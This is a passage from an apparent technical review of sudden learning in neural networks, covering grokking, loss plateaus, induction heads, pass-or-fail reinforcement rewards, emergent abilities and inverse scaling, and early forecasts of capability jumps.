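Lin and Wang also report loss barriers that shrink towards zero when the pulse comes later. They took the undisturbed run and the disturbed run, each at the moment it first reached 95% test accuracy, and measured the test loss along the straight line between them. The shrinking barriers mean that late pulses affect when the network reaches a general solution, but no longer which one it reaches. Both networks had already generalised, so the experiment does not measure how high the loss is between a memorising network and a generalising one. Training also does not use the test loss.

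For two of the tasks, the researchers selected networks with long plateaus and sharp jumps. On the odd-or-even task, 105 of 1,000 networks qualified, and the researchers analysed the first 30. They used 16 unselected networks for modular addition, and the pattern was at least as consistent there, so selection probably didn't create it.

The odd-or-even networks also pose a problem for the simplest version of the explanation by Liu and colleagues. The networks' overall parameter size stayed within about 4% of its value at memorisation for the whole plateau, even though weight decay was already determining how fast they moved towards generalisation. Lin and Wang think gradient descent was rebuilding the parameters about as fast as weight decay reduced them, so the parameters could change direction without changing in overall size.

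### Whether added noise can settle the question

Noise tends to help networks generalise, but it is a poor test for a barrier because nearly every account of grokking can explain this effect. Power and colleagues found that random batches and added noise both improved generalisation, and Chan and colleagues found that networks generalised sooner with strong noise than with weak noise. Noise can carry a trapped network over a barrier, speed up a random walk along a flat region of the loss landscape, or keep a glassy network mobile. It can also change which solutions training favours. Power and colleagues suggest that noise leads to flatter minima, which may generalise better. In the formula of Rubin and colleagues, too much noise makes the general solution disappear, so even if noise failed to speed up generalisation, that would not refute a first-order transition.

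The size of the effect would be more informative than its direction. If a network waits 10,000 steps behind a barrier, making one attempt per step, doubling the noise level T in Kramers' law should cut the wait to 100 steps, whereas the same change should only halve the wait for a network wandering across a flat region of the loss. Chan and colleagues compared only two noise levels, one very weak and one strong, which is too few to distinguish the two cases.

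Nanda and colleagues, Lin and Wang, and Kataria all removed the noise by using the full training set at every step, and their networks still grokked. Power and colleagues also got some generalisation this way when the training set covered a large share of the table. Noise can speed up grokking, but networks can grok these tasks without it, so escape by random noise cannot be the general explanation.

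### How regular the timing is

If grokking is steady progress, its timing should depend on the training settings in a regular way. Kataria tested this with 384 combinations of settings for small networks learning modular addition or division. For the 297 that grokked, the number of steps was roughly

$$\frac{C}{D^{2.04}\;\lambda^{0.64}\;\eta^{0.50}\;H^{0.27}}$$

where C is a constant, D the share of the table used for training, λ the weight decay, η the learning rate and H the width of the network. Doubling the share of data makes a network grok about four times sooner. Doubling the weight decay makes it grok 1.6 times sooner, doubling the learning rate 1.4 times, and doubling the width only 1.2 times.

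The formula accounts for 73% of the variation in the logarithm of the grokking time (R² = 0.732). Kataria also fitted a version in which the settings can affect one another, and used it to predict grokking times for runs at values left out of the fit. Half of the predictions were within a factor of about 1.5, and one in ten was off by more than a certain factor, which ranged from 2.5 to 3.4 depending on the setting. If the predicted wait is 10,000 steps, the real one has about an even chance of falling between 6,700 and 15,000.

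Regular averages are not enough to rule out a barrier, because Kramers' law also gives a precise average. The spread around the average is better evidence. Kataria fitted a standard model of waiting times to all 356 completed runs, including those that never grokked. A shape value of 1 in this model means that the chance of a jump stays constant however long the network has waited, as it would at a barrier. The fitted value was 1.4, so the chance rises during training. Pooling many different settings tends to lower this value, and runs that differ only in their random seed are, as noted earlier, much more regular. Kataria's text gives 18% of the mean as the largest spread, but the accompanying table lists one setting at 68%. Networks in that setting grokked after only about 350 steps, which left almost no wait to measure.

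The runs that never grokked are the best remaining evidence for a trap. With a weight decay of 1.0 or more, nearly all of Kataria's networks generalised, but at 0.1 fewer than 60% did within 150,000 steps. Kataria conjectures that memorising becomes stable when weight decay is too weak. According to the fitted formula, reducing weight decay from 1.0 to 0.1 should make the wait only 4.4 times as long, which seems too little to explain so many failures. But the formula leaves out the networks that failed, so it probably understates how much weak weight decay delays generalisation. 150,000 steps may also be too few to call the failed networks trapped, since Power and colleagues' division network, which had no weight decay, took nearly a million to generalise.

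## Sudden learning during the training of language models and reinforcement learners

When a network groks, its training loss is already low, and only its performance on unseen data jumps. In many other cases, the training loss stays high for a long time and then drops, so if the network had to pass through a worse state first, the loss should rise before the drop.

### Sparse parity

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, studied a task with no partial credit. The network receives a string of n bits, each +1 or −1, and has to output the product of k of them without being told which ones. When n is 50 and k is 3, there are 19,600 possible triples, and a guess that includes only two of the three correct bits does no better than chance.

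Many kinds of network learned the task anyway, usually after a long stretch at chance followed by rapid improvement. They could not memorise the examples, because every training step used fresh ones. Gradient descent does not seem to find the right triple by random search. If it did, a run would have the same chance of success at every step and a few runs would succeed early, but in a million runs none succeeded near the start. Runs with the same starting weights but different random batches also took similar times, so the timing depended mainly on the starting weights.

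A simplified network that Barak and colleagues analysed shows what happens instead. Divide the bits into three groups, with one relevant bit in each. The network multiplies each bit by its own weight, adds up each group, and multiplies the three sums together. On average, gradient descent leaves the irrelevant weights alone and raises each relevant weight at a rate equal to the product of the other two. If every weight starts at 1, the three relevant weights stay equal, and their common value w follows

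$$\frac{dw}{dt}=w^2,\qquad w=\frac{1}{1-t}$$

Suppose each group also has 100 irrelevant bits. If each has a weight of 1, their sum is a random number with a typical size of 10, which obscures the relevant bit.

| Time t | Relevant weight w | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.03% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 53% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 66% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 93% |

The relevant weights grow fivefold while accuracy barely changes, and nothing ever gets worse. Barak and colleagues proved that the share of time spent near chance approaches 100% as the groups get larger. With 10,000 irrelevant bits per group, accuracy stays below 51% for about 97% of the time.

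In ordinary networks, the largest change in any weight since the start of training grew steadily while loss and accuracy stayed flat. Two of the wider designs had no plateau, and their error fell steadily from the beginning, so the stall depends on the network as well as the task. When the researchers limited the number of training examples, networks grokked the same task, so this hidden growth can come before either kind of jump.

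### Induction heads in language models

A similar jump happens early in the training of language models. Transformers contain attention heads, components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied a pair of heads that together continue repeated patterns. Suppose "Mrs Dursley" appeared earlier in a text and the current token is "Mrs". A head in one layer labels each token with the token before it, so "Dursley" carries the label "Mrs". A head in a later layer, the induction head, matches the current token to that label and makes "Dursley" more likely as the next word.

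Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers during training. To measure in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text, they calculated how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a passage than on the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this difference grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window. The "bump" they describe in the loss curve at this point is a stretch where the loss falls faster, not a rise.

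Some individual predictions did get worse after the jump. The opening of the first Harry Potter book mentions "Mrs Dursley" twice before it mentions "Mrs Potter", and a model became worse at predicting "Potter" because it predicted "Dursley" again. This was a side effect of the new ability, not a stage the model had to pass through to acquire it, and the gains elsewhere outweighed it.

The wait probably occurs because neither of the circuit's two parts can continue a pattern without the other, much like the weights that multiply one another in the parity network. Olsson and colleagues tested the circuit's role by changing the architecture so that a head could do the first head's job itself, blending each token with the one before it while searching. With this change, one-layer models made the jump, which they otherwise never did, and deeper models made it earlier.

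In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. The evidence for large models is weaker because the researchers did not remove heads from them and had only about 15 saved copies from each training run. They could have missed a brief rise in loss between two copies.

### What else happens on a plateau

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, studied such waits in small transformers on several tasks. In the main task, a one-layer network had to copy the first of 16 numbers and then give the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. It quickly learned to copy the first number, but its loss then barely changed until it dropped suddenly.

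The network got worse in one respect before it got better. Within about 50 steps, about 80% of its outputs were the same as the next one, although it had rarely repeated itself at the start. Its internal representations of different output positions also became nearly identical. Gopalani and Hu found that transformers learn repetitive sequences very easily, which probably explains the repetition. A graph of the variety of its outputs would show a valley, but its loss was nearly flat.

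Meanwhile, the share of the network's attention on the relevant numbers rose gradually, including between steps 50 and 150, when the loss was barely falling. To test whether this mattered, the researchers scaled the attention on those numbers during training. Multiplying it by 10 shortened the plateau, and multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 made the plateau much longer. A network that started with attention from a finished run had no significant plateau, while one that started with finished versions of its other main parts still had one.

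The same repetition appears early in the training of large language models. In OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the average similarity between representations fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to about 0.43 at step 600, where 1 means they point in the same direction. These measurements do not show that a particular ability in such models emerges the same way.

### Strategies that get in each other's way

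A network on a plateau has little performance to lose, so the case for barriers is stronger when a network would have to give up a working strategy to adopt a better one. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) created this situation in BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words.

During ordinary training, some of BERT's attention heads suddenly begin to link grammatically related words, such as an adjective and its noun. The loss drops steeply over 20,000 to 30,000 steps. Soon after the pattern appears, the model starts to do much better on a test of whether it prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones.

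Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewarded or penalised attention between related words. The table gives averages over three random seeds after 100,000 steps.

| Treatment of the attention pattern | Loss on hidden words | Score on the grammar test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 74% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

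Encouraging the pattern helped early in training but hurt later. Suppressing it led the model to another strategy, which began to affect the loss at around step 6,000. For a while this model did better than the ordinary one, but it ended up worse. Suppressing the pattern for 3,000 steps gave a small benefit that disappeared with longer training.

The outcome depended mostly on when the researchers stopped suppressing the pattern. If they stopped before the other strategy took hold, the pattern formed, sometimes earlier and more strongly than usual. If they waited much longer, it never appeared suddenly, and the model's loss stayed higher than an ordinary model's. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model cannot go through the transition to the other strategy first and then the transition to the pattern. The results were worst when the researchers stopped suppressing the pattern in the middle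 of the transition to the other strategy.

This looks like a trap, and unlike most of the evidence so far, it comes from a realistic language task. But nobody measured the loss between the two strategies. It may rise between them, or it may be almost flat because the other strategy already corrects most of the errors that would have pushed the model towards the grammatical pattern. The model might also have escaped with more training, since the researchers followed it only to 300,000 steps. And as with the linear network of Ersoy and Wiesner, they had to put the model in the trap, because an ordinary BERT acquires the pattern without help.

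Networks can also stop using a working strategy without any rise in the training loss. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) showed transformers a series of labelled handwritten characters, then asked for the label of another character. The network could copy the label of a matching character in the series or memorise each character's label, which stayed the same throughout training. To see which method it used, the researchers tested it on series with new labels, where only copying works.

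Success on this test rose, then declined as training continued, while the training loss kept falling. An earlier experiment with the same settings stopped after 500,000 steps, before copying peaked, so it did not show the decline. Singh and colleagues call the decline the opposite of grokking, because the network moves from a more general method to a less general one. A penalty on large weights, which often encourages grokking, seemed to prevent the decline.

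*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) examined how the change happened in a two-layer version of the network. The final strategy was a hybrid in which the network recalled a character's label from memory but chose only among the labels in the current series. The second layer hardly changed during the switch. Heads in the first layer gradually stopped passing information from each token to the next and instead made each token attend to itself. Because the two strategies share the second layer, the network could replace one with the other without first dismantling a working circuit.

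Sharing also helped the copying strategy to appear. When the researchers shuffled the labels between series, so that only copying could work, the network got stuck on a long plateau. When they gave it the second layer of a network that had ended training using the hybrid strategy, it quickly learned to copy. An ability can therefore appear sooner when the data also reward a different strategy that needs some of the same parts.

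The researchers found one small, temporary rise in the real network's loss on a test of the hybrid strategy. A simple mathematical model of the two competing strategies had predicted that the slower one would briefly get worse just as the faster one was nearly complete. The test was separate from training, so the result does not show that the training loss had to rise, only that a component of a later solution can get worse before the network reaches that solution.

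### Why a pass-or-fail reward makes a plateau

Once a language model can write fluently, developers often train it further on problems whose answers a program checks. In GRPO, a common method, the model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the attempts that scored above average more likely. If every attempt fails, they all have the same score and the model learns nothing from the problem.

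Suppose a single parameter θ controls the chance of success, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). If training follows the slope of the average reward, then

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=p^2(1-p)^2$$

Starting from a success rate of 0.1%, the model takes about 1,000 units of time to reach 10% and only 27 more to reach 90%. On average, p rises the whole time. There is no valley, because all failures earn zero reward and a model that already fails almost every time can hardly do worse. The equation leaves out the random wait for a first success, described earlier.

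Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) produced such a jump on purpose in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They adapted *Manufactoria*, a 2010 computer game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry, and invented a small programming language for it so that no model could have seen solutions. In one family of puzzles, the program had to accept tapes that contained a given sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B, a language model with about 4 billion parameters, failed these puzzles even with 128 attempts at each.

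Training with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress. The researchers then rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. This score rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test. They then continued training with the pass-or-fail reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose sharply to nearly 100%.

The warm-up mattered because it produced a few successes to learn from. Each step included 768 attempts, so a success rate of 0.01% gives about one success every 13 steps, while 0.5% gives about four per step. A fiftyfold improvement from the first rate to the second looks flat on a graph that runs from 0 to 100%. Plotting the success rate on a logarithmic scale would show whether the model was improving during those 450 steps or made no progress until a lucky discovery.

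### Partial credit and easier problems

The earlier example of a task with ten parts shows why partial credit helps. If the model gets each part right half the time, a pass-or-fail reward helps it improve a given part only when the other nine are right, which happens on average once in 512 attempts. With a tenth of a point for each correct part, the average training signal for that part is 51 times as strong, and it doesn't weaken if the model is worse at the other parts.

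However, partial credit may create a true valley. A *Manufactoria* program that rejects every robot passes all the tests in which rejection is the right answer, and small changes towards a real solution might make it fail some of those tests before it passes any others. This may be why the partial score levelled off in the experiment, though Sun and colleagues did not test this explanation. Switching back to pass-or-fail scoring would remove such a valley, because all incomplete programs would then score the same.

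The warm-up failed on a harder family of puzzles. The share of tests passed rose a little and levelled off, and no program ever passed them all. On the original family, training on related puzzles could replace partial credit, depending on the kind of puzzle. Practice on recognising colour patterns led to near-complete success, but practice on puzzles of similar difficulty that treated colours as binary digits did not.

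Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, had less success with changes to the reward. Their task was to find a path through a network of points. They tried methods that give more detailed rewards, encourage varied attempts, or work out which steps deserve credit, but none helped a model that never produced a correct answer. Adding easier examples to the training set did help, with no change to the algorithm. Partial credit works only if it rewards a step that the model can already take and that leads towards a full solution.

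Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, explain mathematically why easier problems help. They analysed a one-layer transformer that can already carry out single steps but must learn to chain them, and that receives a reward only for the right final answer. Beyond a certain number of steps, the slope at the start of training is exponentially small, but feedback on every step removes this obstacle.

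Training on a mixture of problem lengths can also make progress steadier, if the gaps between lengths are small. Suppose a model gets each step right 90% of the time. It solves 43% of 8-step problems, 19% of 16-step problems and 0.02% of 80-step problems. If the training set includes all three lengths, the model keeps earning rewards on the 16-step problems after it has nearly mastered the 8-step ones. With only the 8-step and 80-step problems, it has to become almost perfect on the short ones before it makes noticeable progress on the long ones. Huang and colleagues proved that large gaps produce long plateaus followed by rapid jumps, while small gaps make the plateaus much shorter. During a long plateau, training on the short problems continues to sharpen the model's attention even though the rewards from them have almost stopped rising. In experiments with multiplication, a range of lengths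 without large gaps gave steady progress, while widely spaced lengths gave delayed jumps or plateaus that never ended.

Performance on the same task can therefore jump or rise smoothly, depending on what else is in the training set. A laboratory that trains on problems of every difficulty should see fewer jumps than one that trains only on very hard problems.

Occasional success does not guarantee progress, though. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) describes hard problems on which a model keeps receiving some reward throughout training but never improves, and others that start out equally hard but improve smoothly. Lucky guesses could be one reason. In the theory of Huang and colleagues, an attempt that reaches the right answer through wrong steps receives full reward but gives the model no useful direction for improvement. If so, a success rate above zero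 is weak evidence that a jump is coming.

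## Comparisons across model sizes: emergent abilities and U-shaped results

The best-known claims about sudden gains in AI come from graphs that compare finished models of different sizes, not from tracking one network through training. Such a graph can jump or dip for reasons that have little to do with how any of the models learned.

### The 2022 claim

Wei and colleagues' examples include MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Models from three families did no better than guessing at about 10 billion parameters or fewer, but clearly better at 70 to 280 billion. Another example tests whether a model understands a word's meaning in context. GPT-3 failed this test at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the changes they had proposed.

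Those sizes are now out of date. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a 2024 model that Zhao, Qin and colleagues used in their experiments for *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), beats chance on MMLU with half a billion parameters. GPT-3 needed 350 times as many. Wei and colleagues had warned that better training data could lower the thresholds, so a jump at a particular size reflects the training methods of the time as much as the ability.

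### How scoring can create a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many of the jumps came from harsh scoring. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a point only if every token is right. The arithmetic is the same as for the task with ten parts, except that here the models differ in size.

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that the whole answer is right | Average number of wrong tokens |
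|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 98% | 82% | 0.2 |

In general, if a model with N parameters has an average loss of ℓ(N) per token, its chance of getting all L tokens right is roughly

$$\text{accuracy}\approx e^{-L\,\ell(N)}$$

If the loss halves with every tenfold increase in size, from 0.8 to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, accuracy on ten-token answers rises from 0.03% to 2%, 14%, 37% and 61%. The smallest model would probably score zero on a test of 1,000 questions, which makes the later rise look even more sudden. The formula assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues accept is false, but its curves look much like the published ones.

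"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability result from how answers are scored, using GPT-3 models of four sizes on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. As model size increased, accuracy on the longer answers jumped, but the number of wrong tokens in those same answers fell steadily. With enough extra questions, even the smallest model scored above chance.

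Multiple-choice scoring can produce a jump too, because it counts only whether the right option received the highest probability. If that probability rises from 0.26 to 0.28 to 0.30 while the most likely wrong option stays at 0.29, the score goes from 0 to 0 to 1. The Brier score measures the squared gap between the right option's probability and 1, which shrinks gradually from 0.55 to 0.52 to 0.49. When Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score to rescore tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had shown jumps, the jumps disappeared.

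Schaeffer and colleagues also examined a list of claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of them appeared under two metrics, multiple-choice grading and exact matching of the whole answer. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks used each metric, because two metrics that most tasks used would account for most of the jumps anyway. Chance may also have contributed, since about 220 tasks, 40 metrics per task and 10 model families give some 88,000 curves in which to find a jump.

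The jump is still real for someone who needs the whole answer to be right. A calculator that gets one digit in ten wrong is nearly useless, but it becomes useful if the error rate falls to one in a thousand. A forecaster can anticipate the change by tracking a smoother measure, as Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) do with token-level statistics in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*.

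### Jumps that survive a better metric

Some jumps remain when the metric changes, and Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that every jump is an artefact. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2024) tested 56 models using a version of the Brier score. On this measure, performance still rose sharply on MMLU and arithmetic, but it improved smoothly on questions in Persian, where accuracy had jumped.

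Some tasks also have a true minimum model size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer cannot solve without a certain number of layers, whatever the scoring method. Zhao and colleagues found a similar limit in networks that learned to count from one number to another. Every one-layer network counted almost perfectly over the lengths it had trained on, but none could count over twice that length, no matter how wide it was. In such cases the smaller network cannot represent the solution at all, so the obstacle is not a series of worse intermediate states that it would have to pass through.

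*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) finds that sudden rises, falls and curves with no trend are all common, and that fewer than half of the tasks it examines scale predictably. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that as few as 39% of tasks may scale reliably, and that well-chosen metrics reduce the irregularity but don't eliminate it.

### When middle-sized models do worse

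A valley across model sizes requires middle-sized models to do worse than small ones. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest, offered money for tasks on which performance falls as models grow. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023) reports that the contest drew 99 submissions, 11 of which won prizes. None won either of the two higher grades of prize, mainly because nobody had shown that the failures would matter much in practice.

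One winning task inserts "not" into ordinary questions, such as whether a beagle is not a type of dog or not a type of pigeon. Small models guess and get about half of the questions right. Larger models connect beagles with dogs, overlook the "not" and choose "dog". McKenzie and colleagues call the easier question a distractor task. If a model answers the real question on a share t of the items, falls for the distractor on a share d and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is

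$$t+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-t-d)$$

A small model with t = 0 and d = 0 scores 50%, a middle-sized one with t = 0.1 and d = 0.6 scores 25%, and a large one with t = 0.8 and d = 0.1 scores 85%. The middle-sized model scores lowest even though it knows more than the small one. It has learned what a beagle is, which a correct answer also requires.

Other winning tasks give instructions that conflict with text the model has memorised. When asked to complete "Absence makes the heart grow" so that the quotation ends in "heavy", larger models more often choose "fonder". McKenzie and colleagues attribute the remaining cases to errors that models copy from human writing and to worked examples that are correct but misleading.

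In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) then ran all 11 tasks on four sizes of PaLM. The largest was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. As model size increased, performance fell and then rose on six tasks, kept falling on four, and rose throughout on one. McKenzie and colleagues point out that on three of the six, the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones. With only four sizes, an upturn can also depend on a single model's result.

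Results for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, were just as mixed. On a task about whether a bet had been wise, accuracy had fallen across three sizes of GPT-3 and again in GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 scored 100%. On the altered quotations, it did worse than every GPT-3 model. The opposite reversal occurred on a task where models had to repeat or capitalise a sentence containing a command. Performance improved with size at first, then declined as models began to follow the command.

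Results depend heavily on how the question is put. When Wei, Kim and colleagues added one solved example to the prompt, the four curves that had kept falling became U-shaped or flat. When the example also showed its reasoning, performance on four tasks rose steadily with model size. On a logic task, models of every size became nearly perfect, but the example may have revealed the answer, since every question in that task has the answer "yes". If a sentence or two of extra text can remove a dip, the smaller models probably had much of the ability already.

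Newer models show dips as well. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 benchmark problems on which larger models in the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families do worse than smaller ones. Llama models with 2 to 13 billion parameters got 48–68% of them right, compared with 41–54% for those with 70 to 405 billion. These problems make up only 3.9–11.3% of each benchmark, and selecting them because larger models do worse on them exaggerates the gap. Requiring short answers reversed the ranking. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks on which a model does worse the longer it reasons before answering, so the dip occurs without any change in model size.

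### Splitting the questions by difficulty

Wu and Lo propose that some flat curves hide dips of this kind. They divided the 14,042 MMLU questions into ten groups by difficulty. Performance on the hardest questions fell with model size and then rose, while performance on the easiest rose, fell and then rose again. The two trends roughly cancelled out at first, so the overall score stayed flat. It began to rise sharply at about the size where performance on the easy questions began its second rise. Five BIG-Bench tasks showed the same pattern to varying degrees.

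Distractors may explain the results for the hard group. One question asks where heat "doesn't flow from" and to. On average, the smaller models assigned a 29% probability to the option that would be right without the "doesn't" and 18% to the correct one. For the easy group, Wu and Lo point to double descent, a known pattern in which test error falls, rises and falls again as networks grow.

Part of the pattern may come from how the questions were sorted. Wu and Lo defined a question as hard if the models below the jump did badly on it, then plotted those same models' scores. If the smallest models give each of the four options a probability of about 25%, and middle-sized models have stronger but arbitrary preferences, then questions where those preferences happen to be wrong will land in the hard group and make its curve dip. Questions where they happen to be right will land in the easy group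 and make its curve rise. Sorting the questions using half of the models and plotting the scores of the other half would show how much of the pattern remains.

Wu and Lo also used the pattern to build a forecasting method called Slice-and-Sandwich. It uses only data from models below the jump and sorts the questions into easy, medium and hard. It fits one curve to the easy group and another to the hard group, extends both to larger models and averages them. It then converts the result to accuracy, using the nearly linear relation between the two in the smaller models. On MMLU, this method predicted the coming rise, while the standard method of fitting an S-shaped curve to accuracy did not. On arithmetic, the standard forecast looked reasonable but missed the acceleration.

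Wu and Lo's test is weaker than it sounds because they located the jump by eye, using the full data, and ended the set of smaller models at that point. The forecast therefore relied on knowing where the rise began. They also chose the shapes of the curves (a polynomial of degree 5 for easy questions and degree 2 for hard ones) to fit the pattern they had seen. The tests were retrospective and covered three datasets. A convincing forecast would have to give the model size at which the jump occurs before anyone had trained a model that large.

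### Why a dip across sizes is not a barrier in training

Engineers train each model size separately, as with the dip in instruction tuning, so even a deep dip across sizes gives no information about whether the loss rises at any point during a training run.

A dip can still mislead the people choosing what to build. GPT-3's developers were misled by their results on the word-meaning test even though that curve was merely flat, and a falling curve would have been more discouraging. But a laboratory can get past a dip by training a larger model or trying a different prompt, without waiting for a lucky accident.

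Scores can also fall within a single training run. Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, tested eight open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters at eight points in training. They used 12 tasks, 10 of them from the contest. On five tasks, performance clearly fell during training, and fell faster in the larger models. McKenzie and colleagues saw similar declines in Anthropic's research models. On a task that requires breaking a repeated pattern, accuracy dropped sharply after about a billion tokens in all but the smallest model. Induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, are a plausible cause.

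These networks did pass through states that scored worse on a task, but training lowers the loss on ordinary text, and none of these tests is part of that loss. Becoming better at continuing patterns or recalling famous quotations reduces the loss but also lowers the scores, because the tests penalise those behaviours. The falling scores are therefore not evidence of a barrier, just as the rising test loss in grokking is not.

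### Two clusters of outcomes at the same size

A graph of score against model size usually shows one training run per size, so readers can't see how much the score depends on chance. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 random seeds at each size, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks fell into two clusters, those that could add the longer numbers and those that mostly failed.

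As size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of successful runs rose gradually. For example, suppose successful runs score 90%, failed runs score 5%, and the chance of success at four increasing sizes is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The average score rises steadily, from 22% to 39%, 56% and 73%. A laboratory that trains one model at each size has a 54% chance of seeing a single clean jump from 5% to 90%, and a 39% chance of seeing the score fall at least once by luck.

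The clusters remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer, so they are not an artefact of harsh scoring. There was also a real threshold, since no network succeeded with fewer than three layers, or with only one attention head per layer. But some runs succeeded at sizes well below those where most did, so a graph with one run per size would usually put the threshold too high.

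Training large models 80 times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B and trained it further on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When the questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the 80 runs scored close to zero because the models did not answer in the required format. At 10%, one cluster of runs still scored near zero, while another scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, all the runs scored around 25% or higher. The jump was mainly in the models' use of the answer format rather than their knowledge of the subjects.

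A failed run may have learned a different rule, as happened in a grammar experiment where networks had to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct rule and a simpler one, which moves the first auxiliary verb to the front. Given "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the simpler rule produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Scores for three-layer networks clustered around 70%. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they consistently applied the wrong rule. Someone who trained a single six-layer network and got one of these could conclude that doubling the depth had destroyed the ability.

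Luck can even produce a U-shape in average accuracy. On the counting task, average accuracy fell and then rose as four-layer networks became wider, because the chance of a successful run dipped. The accuracy of the successful runs rose throughout. Nobody knows why networks of middling width succeeded less often.

A barrier would also produce two clusters of runs, with the odds of landing in each changing gradually with model size. If a run's chance of crossing the barrier doesn't depend on how long it has already trained, some runs will have crossed by the end of training and others won't. Larger networks will have crossed more often if their average wait is shorter. But the same clusters would appear if the starting weights, or the first few batches of data, permanently set which solution each run reached.

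More training would separate the two explanations. If runs escape a barrier at a constant rate and 40% have done so after 30,000 steps, about 64% should have escaped after 60,000 and 78% after 90,000. If each run's outcome is settled early, the share should stay at 40%. Zhao and colleagues compared runs only at the end of training, and they lowered the learning rate during training, which would have suppressed late escapes. A longer test would have to keep the learning rate up.

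The training loss in the Qwen experiment gives some evidence against a barrier. It formed a single cluster, even though the loss on MMLU questions formed more than one. If the failed runs were stuck at a much worse solution, their training loss should have been visibly higher, though an average over so much text could hide a small difference. Another useful experiment would be to restart many runs from the same initial weights with the data in a different order. If both clusters reappeared, the initial weights alone could not determine the outcome.

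## Tests of forecasts made from training dynamics

Researchers have found many quantities that change inside a network before its performance jumps. Finding such a quantity after a jump is much easier than using one to forecast a jump. A signal that appeared at step 1 of every training run would precede every jump but wouldn't help predict any of them. A useful signal has to appear before the jump, be absent from runs where no jump follows, and indicate roughly when the jump will happen.

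Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, turned these requirements into a scoring method. A forecaster may raise one alarm per run, using only data from earlier steps. The lead time is the number of steps between the alarm and the jump. The forecaster may raise false alarms in at most 5% of the runs where the ability never appears. It must also give a time interval for the jump, and the researcher must fix the forecasting rule before training the networks used to test it. Howe found no previous warning signal that anyone had scored this way.

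### Oscillations in the first 400 steps

In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tried to identify early which networks would never generalise, to avoid wasting computation on them. They trained two-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 and on combining rearrangements of five objects. For each network, they took the training loss over the first 400 steps, filtered out its slow trend and added up the squares of what remained. This sum is large if the loss swings widely. They mapped it across many learning rates and strengths of weight decay, and the map resembled that of test accuracy at 10,000 steps.

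The evidence is mainly this visual resemblance, with no alarm threshold and no count of false alarms. Learning rate and weight decay affect both maps, so a forecaster who knew only those settings might have done as well. Notsawo and colleagues also counted every network that generalised as having grokked, even without a delay. The oscillations did not indicate when the jump would happen.

Notsawo and colleagues attribute the oscillations to the network's escape from "sharp mountains surrounding local optima", which would be evidence for barriers if they are right. Their argument relies on plots of the loss along single straight lines. In these plots they saw two minima of the training loss, only one of which also had a low test loss. The earlier experiments with straight lines showed that a network can go around an obstacle that lies on such a line. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in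 *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, add that a random slice through the landscape almost always looks like an ordinary curved surface, which hides the flat directions. Notsawo and colleagues themselves urge caution about reducing so many dimensions to one.

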